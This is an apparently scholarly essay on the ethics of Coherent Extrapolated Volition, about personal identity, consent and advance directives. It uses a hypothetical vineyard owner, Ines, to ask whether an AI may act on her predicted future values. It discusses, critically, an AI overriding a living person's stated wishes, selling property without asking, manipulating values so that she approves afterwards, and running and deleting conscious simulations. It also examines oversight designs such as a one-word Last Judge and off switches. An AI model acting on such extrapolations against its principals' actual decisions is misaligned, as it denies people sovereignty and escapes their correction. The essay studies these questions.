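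If only connectedness matters, Ines has less reason to care about herself in the distant future, because connectedness fades with time. At some point she might have little more reason to care about her future self than about a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an objection based on deliberate self-development. Someone who works for years to become less selfish breaks many links with her past, but this doesn't seem to weaken her reason to care about the person she becomes. One compromise is to count both connectedness and continuity, so that continuity preserves some of that reason and lost connections reduce it. Parfit left their relative weights open.

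Parfit did draw a moral conclusion from fading connections. He imagines a man of ninety, a deserving winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve punishment, because so little connects him with his younger self. If a weak connection can reduce a person's responsibility for what her earlier self did, it seems natural that it can also reduce her right to decide for that self. Fifty years of reflection might make Ines wiser but also give her less right to sell the vineyard on behalf of the woman she was when she began.

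### The young Russian

Parfit's example of a change of values is a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man she is then married to is only his "corrupted later self".

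In middle age, the landowner asks his wife to revoke the document. Normally, the person who received a promise can cancel it, whatever the promise was. Even if a general tells his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, they should retreat if he later tells them to. We make exceptions when something clouds a person's judgment, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold. But the landowner is thinking clearly. His wife can believe that he is unable to release her only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made her promise to someone else. Parfit finds this plausible. She is loyal to the young man she married, as someone might be loyal to the dead.

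The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws almost the opposite lesson, that the promise may no longer bind her if connectedness is what matters. In both cases, the landowner isn't quite the man she made the promise to. Parfit infers that he can't release her from it, but one could also infer that nobody is left for her to owe anything to.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, thinks Parfit applies his principles selectively. If promises belong to selves, one self can't commit another, yet the young Russian is giving away land that only his later self will own. Beck adds that the wife has presumably changed in twenty years too, so the promise may bind her less. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories and traits, which should leave him some right to release her. Beck also points out that if the husband's change of ideals amounts to death, his wife is a widow,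 and the document requires a wife's consent.

Beck's objection applies to Ines. The young Russian wanted to control his later self's land, whereas an AI that obeys an extrapolated Ines lets a later self control the present Ines's land. If the later Ines counts as a separate self, she has no more right to sell the present Ines's vineyard than the young Russian had to give away the older man's estate. If they are one self, the only instruction that self has actually given is to keep the vineyard.

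A defender could answer that the extrapolated Ines provides evidence of what would be good for the real Ines rather than giving orders, and that this evidence need not come from the same person. A doctor can know what is good for Ines without being Ines. This is a fair answer, but it gives up the idea that the AI is simply obeying Ines. It also leaves Rosati's objection unanswered, that Ines might not care what such an adviser wanted for her.

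Yudkowsky writes that CEV would have no moral authority, and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. But he also calls it silly to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be opposing the position you would otherwise have reached. Ines might never have reached that position, because left alone she might never find the letters. In that case the later Ines who wants to sell would never exist, whereas the Russian's older self did.

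### When people say that someone has changed into somebody else

Philosophers usually test theories of identity against their own reactions to strange cases, but researchers have also asked other people for theirs. *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviews several of these experiments. In one from 2005, Blok, Newman and Rips described a patient called Jim, whose doctors removed his brain, destroyed his body and put the brain into a new body. Participants agreed that the recipient was still Jim if his memories had survived the operation, and disagreed if they had not.

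Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five experiments in which people judged how far a change in one feature would make somebody a different person. Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and empathy, had the largest effect. Memory, especially emotional and autobiographical memory, also mattered a fair amount, while perception and other basic mental abilities mattered least. *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, which also compared morality with ideology and religion.

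Participants treated changes in preferences and desires as less important than moral changes. Ines's love of the terraces could look like a preference or like part of her moral character. If she loses that love and sells to make amends to the neighbour's family, people may see the same conscientious woman acting on new information, but they may say she is no longer herself if she sells because family obligations now bore her.

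In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols then studied real changes. They recruited 248 people who had a family member with one of three diseases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*. Frontotemporal dementia often impairs moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease mainly affects memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mostly impairs movement. According to the association's *Who Are You?*, ALS served as a control because its psychological effects are much milder.

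Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person. In the statistical models, moral changes contributed most to this impression, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Moral changes were also associated with worse relationships between patients and their families. These findings are much better evidence than stories about brain transplants of how people react to changes in someone they know. But they cover only relatives' impressions, and a patient might disagree.

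Starmans and Bloom made the most serious criticism in 2018, arguing that this research misreads what participants meant by confusing identity with similarity. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* tries to answer this objection. A woman may say that her husband has become a stranger, but she still signs his hospital forms as his wife, and nobody thinks he is literally a different man. If the objection is right, the experiments reveal little about numerical identity, but they are still relevant to Ines's second complaint, that someone so unlike her shouldn't speak for her.

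Earp and colleagues also warn that most participants came from Western, educated and relatively rich societies, so people in other cultures may judge differently. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give moral changes less extra weight, and sometimes none.

### Why improvement looks like the true self

Whether people judge someone to be the same person depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. Kevin Tobia gave people versions of the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron bar passing through his head. In some versions Gage's character improved, and in others it got worse. People were more likely to say that he was still the same person when he had improved. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* adds that even very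 large changes can seem to preserve identity if people approve of them, while smaller changes for the worse may not.

A study of addiction by Earp, Skorburg and colleagues fits this pattern. American participants rated a character who became addicted to drugs as closer to "a completely different person" than to completely the same person. They thought his morals had worsened and he had drifted away from his true self. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) report that earlier experiments found that adults see another person's true self as morally good.

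Vilius Dranseika, commenting on the Brains Blog, doubted that Tobia's two stories described equally large changes. If people expect character to improve with age, a decline may strike them as the bigger change. Dranseika tried to check this in a small pilot study, but participants rated both changes as so large that the scale left little room for a difference.

Tobia suspects that people think of a human life as developing in a particular direction. Few people would doubt that a two-year-old who speaks in one-word sentences could become a fluent adult of twenty-two and still be the same person. Tobia expects that people would be less sure if a fluent adult declined over twenty years into someone who spoke like a two-year-old. He also thinks that some improvements, such as turning into a god, would be too extreme for someone to remain the same person. *Investigating the Moral Self* cites a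 study by Prinz and Nichols in which moral changes, whether for better or worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss did.

These findings should worry anyone who wants people to check an extrapolation. A proud Ines would never part with the land, while a fair-minded Ines would give some of it back. The number of values they share is the same whichever of them came first. But people who admire fairness will probably see growth if the proud Ines becomes the fair-minded one, and loss if the change goes the other way. They may then mistake their preference for the fair-minded Ines for evidence that the extrapolation revealed the real one.

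CEV is particularly exposed to this bias, because it extrapolates people towards who they wish they were and describes the result as their having "grown up farther". Judges would tend to recognise the original in an extrapolation they liked, even if it had kept only one value in ten, and might see a stranger in one they disliked that had kept nine. Perhaps the bias is justified because what is best in people is the most important part of who they are. That claim would need a separate argument, since people would recognise the improved Ines just as readily if it were false.

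Yudkowsky considers whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He says that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He is surely right that horror at a future self doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. But the example is persuasive partly because his readers approve of the change. If a country abolished slavery and then brought it back, few people would say its citizens had grown up.

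### A second Ines

So far, the extrapolated Ines could have been either a prediction made by the AI or the living woman many years later. Suppose instead that the AI copies the structure of her brain into a computer, gives the copy the letters, and runs it for fifty simulated years while Ines keeps pruning outside.

Parfit describes a similar situation, in which a scanner records the exact state of his body and a machine on Mars builds a replica. In one version, the scanner leaves him alive on Earth. He thinks that snow is falling, and a few minutes later the replica wakes up, seems to remember having just thought so, and concludes that it must be cold. The replica believes he had both thoughts, but he had only the second. The simulated Ines would make the same mistake about thirty harvests, which she would remember but would not have attended.

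On any theory of identity, there are now two of them, and one can read the letters while the other doesn't. The psychological criterion, read literally, has an even stranger result if it allows any cause of continuity. It requires that nobody else be continuous with the earlier Ines, so the woman among the vines would stop being Ines when the AI started the program. Nobody should accept this result, and we can avoid it by requiring that the continuity have a normal cause or by basing identity on the brain.

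If the simulation is conscious, the AI has created someone who can suffer. She may grieve for her family's good name and miss people she can never touch. Once the fifty years are over and the AI has its answer, it may switch her off. The simulated Ines won't have harmed the living Ines, who may never hear of her.

Yudkowsky would rather have the AI predict without creating conscious simulations of people, though this would make its predictions less accurate. An AI needs only a rough model of Ines to predict that she would plant uphill after seeing a soil survey, but it may need to model nearly everything about her to predict whether old letters would end her love of a place. So a ban on conscious simulations would reduce accuracy most for the extrapolations that might change her final values.

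The bias that Yudkowsky fears could even affect the case for banning sentient simulations. What makes a simulation sentient is one of the moral questions people would have to settle, and the ban might prevent the AI from working out what they would decide. Yudkowsky asked his readers to raise the problem again in a year.

He returned to it in a 2008 essay, *Nonperson Predicates*. A predicate here is a test that a program can apply. Deciding exactly which computations are people may require a full theory of consciousness, so he proposed a test that only identifies some computations as definitely not people. An AI could then run only the programs that the test cleared. The test may reject harmless programs, which loses some accuracy, but it must never clear a person, because that mistake could kill someone. The hard part is finding a test that is safe and still clears models detailed enough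 to be useful.

Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for wrongs that an AI commits against minds inside its own computations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI that creates vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology, then destroys them once it has learned what it can from them. Extrapolating people's values gives even a well-meaning AI a reason to do this. Simulating a thousand versions of Ines to decide the future of one vineyard, with each version reflecting for fifty years, would create 50,000 years of experience. Simulating each of eight billion people once for fifty years would create 400 billion years.

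Some philosophers and scientists doubt that a simulation could experience anything. John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anybody wet, and argued that running a program isn't enough for a mind. On Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects within a system, not on the program it runs, so an ordinary computer could simulate a whole brain and have almost no experience. David Chalmers defends the opposite view with a thought experiment in which chips that do the same job replace a person's neurons one at a time. He argues that it would be odd if her experience faded while she kept sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.

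Nobody has settled this dispute, and the uncertainty matters when many simulations are run. If there were a one in ten chance that such simulations are conscious, the thousand versions of Ines would involve an expected 5,000 years of real experience. Treating the chance as zero would be reckless, even if expected values are a poor guide when the probability is little more than a guess.

If the doubters are right, nobody suffers in the simulation, but nobody in it learns what life in the port city is like either. The AI ran the simulation to find out how Ines would feel once she knew that. When the simulation says it loves the city, it could still be accurately predicting what Ines would say, but it isn't giving the testimony of someone who has tried the life. Yudkowsky would be satisfied with an accurate prediction. He adds that if human judgment depends on some special power of carbon that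 silicon lacks, the AI won't be able to predict people's moral judgments, and CEV will fail early and harmlessly. That failure would reveal a simulation that behaved differently from Ines, but not one that behaved exactly like her and felt nothing.

### Whether Ines could give permission for the copy

An AI might try to avoid wronging anyone by asking Ines before it copies her. If Ines agrees, the simulated woman will seem to remember agreeing, much as Jane seemed to remember Venice. But the simulated woman didn't exist when Ines agreed, so she has a quasi-memory of someone else's decision.

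Parfit notes that a person can promise to help all of somebody's later selves, but that it is much less clear whether she can commit her own later selves to anything. Beck goes further, arguing that one self can never bind another. On his view, Ines's permission can cover what the AI does to her, including scanning her brain and keeping the data, but not what it does to the woman in the simulation.

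The case for letting Ines decide is stronger than this suggests. People agree to surgery even though a later self will feel the pain, and nobody thinks they are imposing on a stranger. At the moment of copying, Ines is as closely connected with the copy as she is with herself the next morning. Parfit's view therefore makes it hard to explain why she may decide for the woman who wakes up after an operation but not for the copy.

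But a surgical patient usually has the operation for her own later good, while the copy goes through her fifty years for somebody else's benefit. The patient can also refuse further treatment when she wakes up. Volunteers in medical research can withdraw too, and Earp and colleagues cite experiments on whether people think they keep that right after a psychological change. An AI could give the copy the same right, but it isn't clear what withdrawing would involve. Stopping the program might amount to killing her. Letting her live on in a simulated valley, with company, might be kinder, but extrapolation would then take far more resources.

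Ines should at least consider the copy's side before she signs. If the AI makes a thousand copies, 1,001 women will remember signing, and only one of them will still have the real vineyard. Ines should ask whether she would sign if she expected to wake up as any of them with equal probability. If she would, her permission would be more serious than if she had signed assuming that the bad part would happen to someone else. But she would still have decided before the copy existed, and the copy would grow less like her with every simulated year. If the copy lost one in ten of her remaining values each year, on average she would have less than 1 per cent of the original values after fifty years.

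By then, the copy may want the vineyard sold and may also want to go on living. An AI that treated her only as an instrument could use the first wish as evidence and ignore the second. But if the AI claims that the copy has the authority to decide for Ines because she is Ines, only better informed, it can't easily deny the copy a say in whether to switch her off.

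## Which kind of consent could authorise an extrapolation

An AI needs some kind of permission before it changes what Ines values or acts on what she would value, even if it never simulates her. Asking her seems the obvious way to get it. Doctors ask patients before they operate, and they explain the operation first because permission means less from someone who doesn't understand the choice.

A surgeon can describe an operation without performing it, but the AI can't fully describe the old letters without telling Ines what they say. If she decides before it tells her, she doesn't know what she is agreeing to. If she decides afterwards, she may be judging by values that the letters gave her rather than by how she cared about the vineyard before.

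The AI could tell her something in between.

| What the AI tells Ines | What she can then agree to | What hearing it may already change |
|---|---|---|
| There are old letters in the attic | Reading some old letters | Almost nothing |
| They concern how her family got the land | Reading about the founding story | Her confidence in the story |
| Many people who read such things care less about home afterwards | Running that risk | Her confidence, and perhaps some of her attachment |
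| Her great-grandparents took the terraces from a neighbour in debt | Reading the details | The attachment itself |

Each line makes her agreement better informed and leaves her less to refuse.

Perhaps consent doesn't need so much information. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, rejects the common belief that ignorance makes people's decisions less autonomous. Ordinary people may also demand less of consent than philosophers do. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, the abstract of a talk, reports studies in which participants regarded consent as valid as long as the person giving it had the capacity to make autonomous decisions, even if this particular decision wasn't rational or authentic.

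On either view, Ines can validly agree to read the letters after hearing the warning in the third line. In agreeing, she accepts a risk to her attachment. But she doesn't give the AI permission to arrange the letters so that she will stop caring, just as a climber who accepts the risk of falling doesn't give anyone permission to push her.

### Someone who would rather not know

Ines might hear that the letters exist and ask the AI to leave them in the attic. This wouldn't necessarily be cowardice. Many people who had a parent with Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, choose not to take the test that shows whether they carry the mutation that causes it.

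Her refusal is a real decision by the living Ines, but an extrapolated Ines with full information has already read the letters. The AI has therefore overridden the refusal at the first step, if only in a prediction. The adviser in Railton's theory could still recommend that Ines never open the box. But an AI that acted directly on what the informed Ines wants would be using, in Ines's name, facts she had declined to hear.

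Asking can also reveal part of what the AI has found. If it finds the letters and then asks whether she wants to know something upsetting about her family, she has already learned that there is something upsetting to know. It could avoid this by asking when she first starts using it, before it has found anything, whether she would want to hear of discoveries that might change how she feels about the farm. She would then learn nothing about her own family from the question. Her answer might be out of date ten years later, so the AI should repeat the question at regular intervals and not only when it has found something.

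Her wish not to know covers only what she herself learns. The neighbour's descendants may have a claim to the terraces, and she can't decide for them that the letters should stay unopened.

### Agreeing in advance

In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others in advance to hold her to a decision even if she later objects. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, might ask her doctors to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses. The name comes from Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

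These arrangements are easiest to defend when the change is temporary. Once the song ends, Ulysses is glad that nobody untied him. But the effect of the letters won't wear off, so Ines can't expect to return to her old values and thank the AI for having protected them.

Advance directives, which record how people want doctors to treat them once they can no longer decide, raise the harder case of a lasting change. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011), in *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives*, discuss Margo, a patient with Alzheimer's disease who enjoys painting, music and visitors. When she was younger and fiercely independent, she signed a directive refusing all life-sustaining treatment if she ever developed the disease. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, and she asks her doctor for them.

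The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that autonomy gives people the right to shape the story of their whole lives, including what happens once they are no longer competent. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) explains that this view rests on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are in what makes a life go well as a whole, such as achievements, relationships and living up to one's ideals. Margo still has experiential interests, but Dworkin thought that once people lose their sense of their life as a whole, we should look to the views they used to hold about it.

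Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, disagrees. She argues that incompetent patients' interests depend on the capacities they have now, and that compassion and protection matter as well as autonomy. She thinks we should question a directive's authority if following it would harm the patient. Her argument is stronger in the case of the antibiotics, because the younger Margo could describe dementia accurately and still not know that she would be content. Gligorov and Vitrano cite research showing that people are often bad at predicting how they will feel.

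Ines couldn't use either Dworkin's argument or Dresser's to bind her later self not to sell. Dworkin gives Margo's former values authority because she can no longer form a view of her life, but reading letters doesn't take that ability away from Ines. On both views, people should listen to what Ines says after reading the letters.

Franklin-Hall proposes a test that could matter in more extreme cases. He describes Ms Bell, who has dementia and happily gives away heirlooms she used to want to keep in the family, and asks whether she can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can, she has revised her values and the old ones no longer count. If she can't, the old value remains her last real judgment about the heirlooms, even though she still cares about other things. He applies the test only to what is good for a person and leaves aside her right to decide.

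Ines would pass this test a year after reading the letters, because she could explain what she had loved. After fifty years of reflection she might fail it, because she would remember the facts but might no longer understand why anybody would devote a life to one valley, just as most adults can't see why a particular blanket once mattered so much to them. If so, the test would count in favour of the old attachment, even though the later Ines was far more intelligent.

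Prior consent could also work in the other direction. Ines could authorise the AI to act on whatever she would want after long reflection, even against her wishes at the time. This would be actual consent, but to an outcome that neither she nor anyone else has seen. White (2020), in *Personal Identity and Self-Regarding Choice in Medical Ethics*, helps to show what it would be worth. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she gives three reasons why people value making their own choices:

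- They usually know best what will suit them.
- Their choices express who they are, as when someone picks a present for her husband.
- Other adults make such choices, so being denied them is demeaning.

White argues that the first two reasons weaken when people decide for a later self with whom they have little in common. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, similarly thinks that a directive has less authority when the person who signed it has less in common with their later self. The third reason is unaffected. So people should respect Ines's right to sign, but her signature is poor evidence that the arrangement will suit anybody.

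Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock generally defend advance directives, but they list circumstances that cast doubt on a directive. The available treatments may have changed, the patient's interests may have changed radically and in unforeseen ways, the original decision may have been rash, or the patient may have wrongly imagined her future condition. Gligorov and Vitrano find that most of these don't apply to Margo. But radical and unforeseen change is close to the purpose of a fifty-year extrapolation, so an objection that is exceptional in medicine would normally apply.

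A narrower agreement would serve Ines better. She could ask to see the letters and tell the AI not to help her sell any land for a year afterwards. She could let it act on its predictions about pruning and pumps but not about the terraces. White also discusses deep brain stimulation, a treatment with implanted electrodes that may change a patient's personality, and notes that patients need some lasting concerns to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones. Ines could likewise say she would be happy to become less afraid of leaving, but not to become indifferent to her family. Unlike Margo, she would remain competent throughout and could cancel the agreement at any time.

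### What she would have agreed to

If the AI hasn't asked Ines, it might say that she would have agreed had she known what it knows. Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, attacked John Rawls for arguing this way. Rawls had defended principles of justice by claiming that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a pale form of an actual one.

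In one of Dworkin's examples, you own a painting whose value you don't know, and on Monday you would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. Nobody may force you to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that you would have agreed on Monday. In another, you are about to win a hand of poker when the players find that the deck is a card short. The others may say that you would have agreed beforehand to throw in such a hand. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that throwing it in is fair. If you could show that it wasn't fair, they would have no argument left.

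He does allow hypothetical consent to matter for an unconscious man who needs a blood transfusion. If the man would have agreed at the time, this helps to justify the transfusion, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. His will was already inclined towards agreeing when the doctor had to decide. The living Ines's will is not inclined towards selling, so the AI would have to change it first, even if only in a prediction.

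Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends a larger role for hypothetical consent. He starts by making a second objection to it precise:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because she wants to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
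4. So the transfusion is permissible because she wants to go on living.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the argument up to the fourth step but rejects the fifth. Several molecular structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same effect in a living cell, the substance's solubility best explains that effect. Similarly, the patient might have consented because she feared death, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her whichever motive she had, her hypothetical consent is the reason that matters.

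This reply works well when we imagine only that the patient was awake. Enoch thinks it may work less well when we imagine that she was rational, because we are then partly asking what she had good reason to accept. CEV's conditions go well beyond being awake, and the more an AI improves Ines before consulting her, the more her supposed consent depends on somebody's idea of improvement.

Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion is central to her life. The other is terrified of needles and would love to be rid of the fear. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the frightened patient but has a serious reason not to treat the Christian Scientist. Hypothetical consent alone can't explain the difference, since neither would consent. He favours the explanation that the Christian Scientist's refusal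 expresses a deep commitment she endorses, while the other patient regards his fear as alien to him.

Enoch separates two values that people call autonomy: nonalienation, which means living in accordance with one's deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the last word. If his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but he is still entitled to decide about his own dinner. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty, because what he would have decided in other circumstances has no bearing on whether his daughter respects the decision he made.

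So an AI fails to respect Ines's sovereignty if it sells the vineyard because she would agree if informed. She is awake and in the kitchen, so it could ask her. Enoch mentions a colleague who would lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Ines might likewise agree to the sale if asked but resent it if the AI sold without asking.

The AI does no better on nonalienation, because Enoch's account protects the deep commitments people already have, which for Ines include the terraces. His hypothetical conditions bring out commitments like hers and filter out desires such as those that come from a fear of needles. They could justify ignoring a passing mood in which she wants to burn the place down, but they don't cover an extrapolation that changes her deepest commitments and then cites the new ones. The philosopher Sarah Moss suggested to Enoch the case of an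 unconscious Christian Scientist who would have lost his faith had he been awake. This is almost exactly Ines's situation, and Enoch says it isn't clear to him whether people's intuitions about it match those about his other cases.

### Predicting the answer

Hypothetical consent also depends on someone correctly predicting what the person would agree to. Medicine has some evidence on this, because relatives often have to say what an unconscious patient would choose. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in imaginary medical situations, then asked relatives and other surrogates to predict the answers. Across about 2,600 pairs of patients and surrogates, the predictions were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment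 preferences with them.

That accuracy is low, given that the surrogates were predicting preferences the patients already had. If the errors were independent, a surrogate who was right 68 per cent of the time would get five such decisions all right only about 15 per cent of the time (0.68⁵).

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. In a 2016 survey by Wendler and colleagues, most of the hospital patients who took part supported using one. Brian Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a language model trained on a patient's own writings and past decisions could make the predictions more personal. One can test such tools by comparing their predictions with the answers of patients who can still answer.

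No test exists for whether an AI has correctly predicted the wishes Ines would have after fifty years of reflection. Researchers could check whether it predicts her answers to questions about her farm today, but success wouldn't show that it could predict her answers after those fifty years. Also, a patient who wants a predictor used when she is unconscious hasn't said she wants it used while she can speak for herself. Even with a perfect predictor, Enoch's daughter would still have to decide what to do with the salt.

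### Approval afterwards

Perhaps the AI should change Ines's values and then see whether she is glad. The advantage of this retrospective endorsement is that an actual person gives it, and she knows from experience what she is approving. Parents rely on it when they make a child practise the piano.

The weakness is that an AI that made Ines love the port city would probably also make her grateful for it, just as brainwashed people may approve of their brainwashing. Suppose that 90 per cent of people approve afterwards if an honest teacher has changed their values, and 99 per cent approve if a skilled manipulator has. If the two were equally likely to begin with, learning that someone approves reduces the chance that she had the honest teacher from 50 per cent to about 48, so her approval is slight evidence of manipulation. Learning instead that she regrets the change raises that chance from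 50 per cent to about 91, because regret is ten times as common among the teacher's pupils.

Approval afterwards also fails to explain some firm moral judgments, because patients can be wrong in hindsight, whether they approve of a treatment or condemn it. Enoch imagines that the Christian Scientist wakes up perfectly content with the transfusion, since her religion may forbid accepting one but not regard the result as bad. He thinks the doctor still had a reason not to give it to her that didn't apply to the patient who feared needles. In Dworkin's example of the later convert, the patient condemns a transfusion that was justified.

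In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) starts from the idea that consent is extremely important but often suspicious. He then discusses adaptive preferences, which people form to suit their limited options. Approval produced by a persuasive AI deserves at least as much suspicion.

A useful check has to come from a source the AI hasn't influenced. Before she reads the letters, Ines could write down what would count as a bad result, such as losing touch with her sister or being unable to say what she used to love about the harvest. A cousin who has had no dealings with the AI could later compare Ines with the list. The cousin might disapprove of anyone leaving the valley, so a second judge who left long ago would help.

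Someone could also show Ines afterwards how the AI chose and ordered the facts, and what it left out. If she still approves after seeing the omissions, her approval counts for more. Both checks could expose a change that depended on concealment, which approval alone can't do, though neither would prove that the new values are better.

### What CEV offers someone who objects

CEV relies mainly on hypothetical consent, but Yudkowsky adds safeguards. Between people, he would let Fred's "I still disagree" settle the matter, and he wouldn't trust a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He allows exceptions, such as parents and their children.

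He doesn't hold an AI to the same rule because he is thinking of fatal wishes, and he sees little moral difference between granting Fred such a wish and shooting him. This is persuasive about wishes that kill people, but much less so about Ines's wish to keep a vineyard, because she can live with that mistake and correct it later.

Another safeguard is his rule that distant future selves should count more as warnings than as instructions. Ruling out a narrow range of futures takes much less agreement among the extrapolated selves than steering humanity into one narrow future. A few horrified future selves might therefore save the terraces from a bulldozer, but moving Ines to the city would take far more agreement.

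This rule resembles ordinary consent, in which silence counts as a refusal. It also makes sense because it is easier to foresee that people will regret something than to know exactly what they will want. But the "no" comes from predicted versions of people, and it can override a "yes" from living people. CEV's initial design also may not include the rule.

Yudkowsky considers giving a living person the final say before the process becomes irrevocable. This Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He isn't sure a Last Judge would be necessary. His general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do, but he also expects even a good future to contain things that horrify people today, so a narrow-minded judge might reject it.

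The judge gives a one-word answer because Yudkowsky wants to prevent anyone from choosing the future. He lets the programmers stop the process but not direct it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the first design fails, he thinks they should have perhaps three attempts. Choosing one of three outcomes gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence, where a bit is one choice between two equal possibilities. Choosing their favourite of sixteen outcomes would give them four bits and bring them closer to picking the future themselves.

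A Last Judge is better for Ines than nobody, but he doesn't represent her, because she didn't appoint him and he can't exempt her farm while approving the plan for everyone else.

In the essay's questions and answers, a reader named Christian Rovner raises the libertarian objection that a majority of extrapolated people could coerce a minority. Yudkowsky has already admitted that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the rest. Rovner is troubled that nothing in the design rules this out.

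Yudkowsky answers that Rovner is uncomfortable because he thinks some rights are inalienable, whatever the majority wants. But Yudkowsky says an AI can learn about such rights only from human minds. In his view, programmers who wrote in their own list of rights would be taking over the world, however good their intentions. He expects he would get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten. He guesses that the system replacing CEV would include a bill of rights, but he wants humanity to write it.

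Rovner replies that he doesn't want minorities to have power over others, only over themselves, and that libertarianism means not imposing one's will on anyone. Yudkowsky tells him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. His main reason is that people who begin with a collective process can use it to adopt individual control later. If everyone begins with separate control over their own sphere, nobody has the authority to change how the spheres interact, so any mistake in the original rules is permanent.

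He adds that the programmers would have to decide who counts as an individual. An AI that followed only a baby's own extrapolated wishes might turn the baby into a strange "super-infant", because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. Its parents have that wish for it, but a purely individual process would ignore their wishes.

Yudkowsky also accepts that human life includes some effects people haven't consented to. When he was a libertarian, he would have forbidden even the slightest touch without permission, but he came to think this would eliminate much of human nature, including some of the good in it. If Ines's cousin gets drunk at a wedding and blurts out the truth about the terraces, he changes her life without asking, and few people would want a world in which he couldn't. But she can confront him, and he isn't doing the same thing to eight billion other people.

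Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a process that allows coercion. He defends the design only as the more cautious choice under uncertainty. The argument from asymmetry has some force, but it shows only that a collective process could return control to individuals. A majority that enjoys its power may never vote to give it up, and in the meantime a minority can lose things that a later vote will not restore.

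### Consent for oneself and consent for everyone

Ines can agree to let an AI extrapolate her values and advise her on her farm. Even if her agreement is perfect, it can't authorise the AI to act on her extrapolated wishes about her neighbour's orchard. Nor can her neighbours, even if they all agree, consent on her behalf to the AI acting on their extrapolated wishes about her vineyard. CEV combines everyone's wishes into one result that applies to all, so authorising it would require something other than many individual permissions.

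Unanimous actual consent is unattainable. If each of eight billion people had only a one in a million chance of refusing, about 8,000 would refuse. Democracies also lack unanimous consent, and they don't claim that the losers of an election agreed with the result. The losers had a real vote, can see how the others voted, and can campaign to reverse the decision. Yudkowsky expects humanity to move to direct voting once people's decisions match their extrapolated wishes more closely. Until then, a living person's present decision "does count for something", but it can be overridden by what her future self would say.

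Enoch thinks that in politics people care about both nonalienation and sovereignty. A collective extrapolation might do quite well on nonalienation if its results fitted most people's deep commitments. It would do badly on sovereignty, because the votes would belong to predicted versions of people rather than to the people themselves. Elmore and Shapira could both be right about CEV if Shapira means that it would respect what people deeply want and Elmore means that nobody has asked them.

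Suppose the collective result is that families must return land their ancestors took from neighbours in debt, and Ines loses the lower terraces. The AI might be able to justify this to her as fair, as a government might justify a tax, and she could answer that it isn't. If the AI said instead that she had agreed, because she would have agreed if she had known more, it would be making the poker player's argument, and she would only need to answer the part about fairness.
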